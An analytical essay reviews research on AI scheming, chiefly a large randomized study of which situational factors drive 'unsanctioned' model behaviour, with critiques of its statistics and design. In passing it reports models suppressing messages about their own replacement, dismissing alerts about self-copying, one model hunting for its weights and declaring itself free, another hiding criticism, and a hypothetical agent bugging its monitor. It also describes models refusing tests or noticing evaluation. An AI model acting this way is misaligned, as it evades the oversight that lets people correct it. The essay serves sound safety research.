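The blackmail experiments changed one or two pressures at a time, in a few stories that researchers had rewritten until a model misbehaved. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises much of the research on scheming for methods like these, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. People were impressed when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing.

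Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research likewise relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its results. In one study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge after the prompt told them to. The researchers took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In other studies, the prompt tells a model both to complete its task at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless version, where the prompt tells the model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the original result was alarming only because the story involved shutdown.

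Another team at UK AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues work, tried to meet these objections. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied twelve features of the situation independently for 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, which they call environments. They preregistered their questions and collected 628,653 runs.

### Six strategic factors and six others

Each environment gives the model an opportunity for what the researchers call unsanctioned behaviour, which violates norms or the intentions of the people the model works for. For example, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. A security analyst can dismiss an alert about an AI trying to copy itself to another server. The researchers avoid "misaligned" because such actions can have an innocent explanation.

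| Factor | Levels | What the experimenters change |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether the company's aims conflict with the AI's |
| Threat | 3 | Replacement, a milder threat or one to another AI, or none |
| Oversight | 2 | Whether a person will review the AI's actions |
| Efficacy | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything |
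| Reasoning privacy | 8 | What the prompt says about who can read the AI's reasoning |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | 5 | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage |
| Independence instruction | 5 | From acting alone to always consulting people |
| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How the AI should think about its task |
| Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
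| Date | 8 | When the story takes place |
| Reasoning tag | 8 | The label the AI puts around its reasoning |

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with almost any goal have reason to protect themselves and gain resources, because both help them achieve that goal. Such an agent should misbehave more when someone threatens to replace it and less when misbehaving would achieve nothing, but the date of the story should make no difference.

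None of the twelve factors is a full persona, but an instruction to be independent comes close to describing a character. The researchers admit that dividing the factors into strategic and non-strategic is a judgement call. They count a stated goal as strategic, although a model that acts on it may just be following instructions. In some versions, the model is also told to consider what the situation means for the AI's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The researchers count this instruction as non-strategic, although critics of the blackmail experiments blamed it for some of the apparent self-preservation.

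### Why the combinations were random

An environment that varies all twelve factors has 7,372,800 combinations of levels. Running each combination once for a single model would take almost twelve times as many runs as the whole study.

The researchers therefore chose the level of each factor at random for every run, as in a conjoint experiment. Each model did about 2,500 runs per environment on average, and the same runs provide a comparison for every factor. Changing one factor at a time from a fixed starting point would have required separate runs for each factor and shown its effect only at that starting point.

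Unsanctioned behaviour was rare, so the draws gave more weight to the levels the researchers expected to produce it. A goal appeared in 89% of runs, a goal conflict in 75%, and a threat of replacement in 50%. Oversight was absent in 75%, and the unsanctioned action would have worked in 85%. All five levels therefore occur together in about 21% of runs, compared with 2% under equal weights. A run with no goal, no conflict, no threat, oversight and an ineffective action occurs about once in 3,900 runs. If the factors interact, the estimated effects mostly describe situations in which the model is already under pressure.

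Coverage was also incomplete. Only four of the eleven environments varied all twelve factors, because some factors made no sense in the others. The eleven environments were variations on six basic scenarios.

### The regression and its intercept

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of unsanctioned behaviour by adding up the effects of the factors:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

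$P$ is the probability that model $M$ does something unsanctioned in environment $E$. $F_1$ is the level of the first factor in that run, such as "conflict" or "no conflict", and $c_1(F_1)$ is the amount this level adds to the log odds. Suppose $b_{M,E}$ is −3, a goal conflict adds 0.4, encouragement to act independently adds 0.6, and the other terms are zero. The total is −2, which gives a probability of 12%, compared with 5% without those two additions.

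The term $b_{M,E}$ is the intercept. When the researchers analyse several models and environments together, every model shares the same $c$ terms, but each model-environment pair has its own intercept. The intercept therefore includes everything apart from the twelve factors that makes that model more or less likely to misbehave in that environment. If any term in this regression contains anything like a disposition of the model, it is the intercept.

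But an intercept can also reflect how well a model understands the task, and it applies to only one environment. The raw rates show how much the environment matters. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a computer chip purchase, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. In another, the model compiles a review of security alerts and should point out an automated system's wrong decision.

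| Model | Did not send the email | Did not point out the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 94% |

The order of the models reverses between the two environments, and a single intercept per model would describe every model badly except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging over these two environments would make GPT-4.1 look worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but adding a few more environments like the first would reverse that ranking.

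Järviniemi and colleagues study how behaviour changes instead of how common it is, partly because the rate alone can fit more than one explanation. They give the example of a model that resists being shut down in a scenario built to make it do so. The model may care about its survival, or it may be easy to push into almost anything with the right prompt. If the resistance continues after the threat to the model is removed, self-preservation becomes a less likely cause.

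The newest models in the study are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but later models differ at least as much. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 35 scenarios that present threats without time pressure. The models' rates of harmful behaviour differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Two Gemini models had the highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to zero under every type of threat. If a model never misbehaves, there is no variation for a regression to explain, so an experiment like that of Järviniemi and colleagues could reveal little about which factors influence it.

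### Odds ratios

Each effect in the regression corresponds to an odds ratio, which is how many times the odds multiply when a feature changes level. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2.

| Change in rate | Percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 | 1.2 |
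| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 | 2.0 |

Odds ratios suit this study because rates range from zero to nearly 100% across environments. A factor that adds ten points in one environment could not do so in another where the rate is already 95%. But odds ratios are easy to misread. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. That is right for rare behaviour, but if the rate is already 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 means an increase to only 60%.

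### Dividing the explanation between the two groups

The first research question was how much of the behaviour the strategic factors explain. To answer it, the researchers fitted four regressions for each model: one with only the strategic factors, one with only the non-strategic factors, one with all twelve, and one with none. They scored each regression by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the regression gave a higher probability to what the model did.

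Let $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$ be the improvements over the version without factors, for the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and all twelve. The strategic share is

$$\frac{A' - B' + C'}{2C'}.$$

Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the log-likelihood by 50, the others alone by 40, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors contribute 50 of the 100 if they are added first, and 100 − 40 = 60 if they are added after the others. The formula averages the two, which gives 55%. Economists call this method of dividing credit the Shapley value.

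Most models had a strategic share between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly over half. The researchers left six of the 23 models out of this comparison because the factors did not clearly improve the predictions for them. They found no clear trend across four capability groups, which they defined mainly by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

A share of one half is hard to interpret, for the same reasons as the variance shares in earlier experiments. UK AISI acknowledges that other factors could have given a different split. The strategic share would presumably be lower if the goal instruction were counted as an ordinary instruction, or if the dates and reasoning tags were replaced with something more influential. The share also depends on how often each level appears. On the log-odds scale, a goal instruction that appears in 89% of runs produces only about 40% as much variation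 as it would if it appeared in half of them. The non-strategic factors also have more levels, which lets them fit more of the random variation. Järviniemi and colleagues realised late that they should have corrected for this, and expect that doing so would raise the strategic share slightly.

### Which factors mattered

The four individual factors with the largest effects were goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. The odds ratios for goal instructions and goal conflicts were around 1.5, varying by group of models.

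The researchers also fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 model-environment pairs to check whether the effects were consistent in direction. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a statistically significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases, which is good evidence that the effect is not specific to one story. The effects of threats and reasoning privacy were less consistent, and those of oversight and efficacy were even less so.

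Efficacy is perhaps the most interesting of the twelve features, because the theory makes a clear prediction about it. An agent that misbehaves in order to achieve something should stop when misbehaving would achieve nothing. In the environment with the chip purchase, for example, the user's calendar could include a meeting with the email's recipient later that day, so not sending the email would keep nothing from him. Such changes had a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to salient parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions.

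A weaker manipulation of efficacy could also explain it. The goal conflict took up several long messages, while efficacy often depended on a detail like the calendar entry. The researchers did not systematically check whether the models had understood that detail.

The other non-strategic factors had smaller or less consistent effects. Larger amounts of irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Many researchers suspect that models have learned to associate the tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" with safety tests, in which it often appears. The tag had a small effect on the most capable group of models.

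### The trend in goal conflict

More capable groups of models were more sensitive to goal conflict, the most consistent trend with capability. The effect was especially large in the three Claude 4.5 models and came mostly from the email about computer chips, which these models almost always sent when there was no goal conflict.

In a published transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead checked with the user before sending an email. The user, Marcus, wanted to object on ethical grounds to his company's decision to buy chips from AMD. The system prompt told the model to put practical results before abstract principles and to be wary of harming the company. After a very long deliberation, the model listed for Marcus the costs of reopening the decision and asked whether it should still send the email. The study counts this as unsanctioned because the model did not send the email, but many people would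 expect the same from a careful human assistant. The model often responded this way.

The researchers repeated their analysis without this environment and three others where the behaviour was similarly ambiguous. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts became much smaller in the two more capable groups and hardly changed in the other two. The strategic share also fell in the more capable groups. The direction of the effects remained as consistent as before. The trend in goal conflict therefore seems to depend largely on cases that may not be misbehaviour, so it is weak evidence that more capable models are more inclined to pursue their own goals.

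### What makes a model mention a test

Järviniemi and colleagues used the same regression to find out what leads to remarks in a model's transcripts that it may be in a test, but only for the Claude 4.5 models, where such remarks were common. A classifier found at least a suspicion of being tested in 30% of the transcripts it checked from Claude Opus 4.5 and 46% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with about 11% or less for older Claude models. These figures may be too low, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats its own counts of such remarks as lower bounds.

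Mentions of a test had different causes from unsanctioned behaviour. Goal conflicts and threats took up much of the story but at most doubled the odds that a model mentioned a test, which was less than the researchers had expected. Oversight and efficacy had effects of about the same size, though they had little influence on behaviour.

The details that made an action pointless affected how often the three Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test, so these models, at least, seem to have noticed them. This makes it a little more likely that efficacy really does matter little to their behaviour.

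A factor could also influence behaviour by making the model suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how much a stated suspicion changes behaviour, but could not determine this from their data. Other evidence is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing statements of suspicion in a model's reasoning changed the rate of covert actions in one experiment, but had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers in another.

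### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they had to change the environments until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and then to test it (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*).

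Järviniemi and colleagues describe how this could produce a false finding of self-preservation. Researchers write a scenario in which the model faces discontinuation, and the model behaves well. They keep rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves. Then they remove the threat of discontinuation, the misbehaviour declines, and they conclude that the model was protecting itself. But some decline was likely whatever they changed, because an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean.

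Suppose that a threat makes no difference and that the true rate of misbehaviour is 10% in every version of a scenario. Researchers test 20 versions with the threat, running each one 20 times. By luck, the version with the most misbehaviour will typically show it in about 5 runs, or 25%. The researchers then remove the threat from that version, run it another 20 times and get about 10%. The threat appears to have raised the rate by 15 percentage points.

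Rerunning the chosen version with the threat would expose this error, since the rate would fall to 10% there too. But it would not expose the subtler error that arises if the versions really differ and the search found a wording that works well with that particular threat. Replacing the threat with anything else would then lower the rate, even if the model doesn't care about its survival.

The researchers tested each rewrite on random combinations of the twelve factors, looking for changes that raised the average rate rather than the rate in the most provocative combination. They also tested the rewrites on randomly chosen models so that the environments would not suit one model in particular.

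These precautions probably help, but the unequal frequencies weaken the first one. A random combination usually included a goal, a conflict and no oversight, so the researchers mostly learned which rewrites worked under those conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the misbehaviour estimates downward at the rarer levels, though they don't consider it a major problem. The precautions also don't make the environments representative of ordinary use.

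*SchemeArena* selected its 400 scenarios more directly, keeping only those in which at least one model had schemed when given a long-term goal and a hint. Its scheming rates of 22 to 32% without goals, hints or pressure therefore do not measure how often models scheme in general, and the much higher rates with a goal may partly reflect the selection.

### What the regression leaves out

The main regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a goal conflict multiplies the odds by the same number whether or not the AI faces a threat. But under the theory behind the strategic factors, a threat should matter more to an agent that has a goal and can respond to the threat.

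Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs with neither a threat nor a conflict, 2% with either one alone, and 30% with both. Each factor alone only doubles the odds, but a regression without interactions, fitted to equal numbers of runs in the four conditions, would give each factor an odds ratio of about 14. Readers would conclude that a threat is dangerous by itself, when nearly all the danger comes from the combination. Gemma 3 12B had roughly this pattern in the blackmail scenario.

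Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether efficacy matters more when the AI has a goal, when there is no oversight, or when the AI is given certain reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They did not test others because interactions are harder to estimate, are probably smaller than the main effects, and may cancel out across models and environments. The possibility that they cancel out is more a reason to examine models separately than to ignore interactions. The published data include around 2,500 runs for each model in each environment, which might be enough to estimate interactions for the model-environment pairs in which misbehaviour was neither very rare nor nearly universal.

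The twelve factors leave much of the behaviour unexplained. For a few models and environments, the researchers ran some combinations 30 times each, which let them estimate the best that any formula could do at predicting the behaviour. A larger regression that included details specific to each environment achieved about half of that maximum on average, and in many cases the twelve factors alone achieved much less. Some of those details, such as whether a security alert was written in a theatrical style, had large effects, but small changes in the wording of the user's request had almost none. The remaining predictable variation must come from interactions and from features that neither regression included.

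### Innocent explanations

Several kinds of behaviour the study counts as unsanctioned may have little to do with a model's goals. In one environment, the model checks transcripts for cheating by copies of itself and then decides whether deployment should go ahead. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment in nearly every run, and GPT-4o in 89%. But many models had not read all the transcripts, so some of these recommendations were probably careless rather than deceptive.

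In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that it was being tested and refused to take part, though it argued that the right response to a security alert is to report it. The study counted the refusal as unsanctioned because the model did not report the alert. Claude Opus 4 hid a private message that criticised it, on the grounds that the recipient would see the message anyway, although the system prompt said the opposite. The researchers can't tell whether the model was confused or making an excuse.

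Other transcripts are harder to attribute to carelessness, and it cannot explain one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed an alert about its own copy, searched the computer for its weights, and left a file declaring that it was alive and free. The researchers chose this transcript because it was unusual, and the model could have been role-playing.

The difference matters in practice. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and each would need a different remedy.

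UK AISI's summary suggests the results support reading earlier cases of misbehaviour as partly genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious and says it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about why models behave as they do. That caution seems right, because a goal conflict might lead a model to pursue its own goal, but it might also draw the model's attention to an opportunity or give it a reason to check with the user.

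A member of the team makes a similar distinction in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*. The blackmail experiments show that current safety training sometimes fails badly, but not that it fails for the reason given by the theory of instrumental convergence. That reason would make the problem much harder to fix. The post recommends writing explicit accounts of how a model makes decisions, including what it believes about its situation, and judging them by how well they predict its behaviour in environments not used to develop them.
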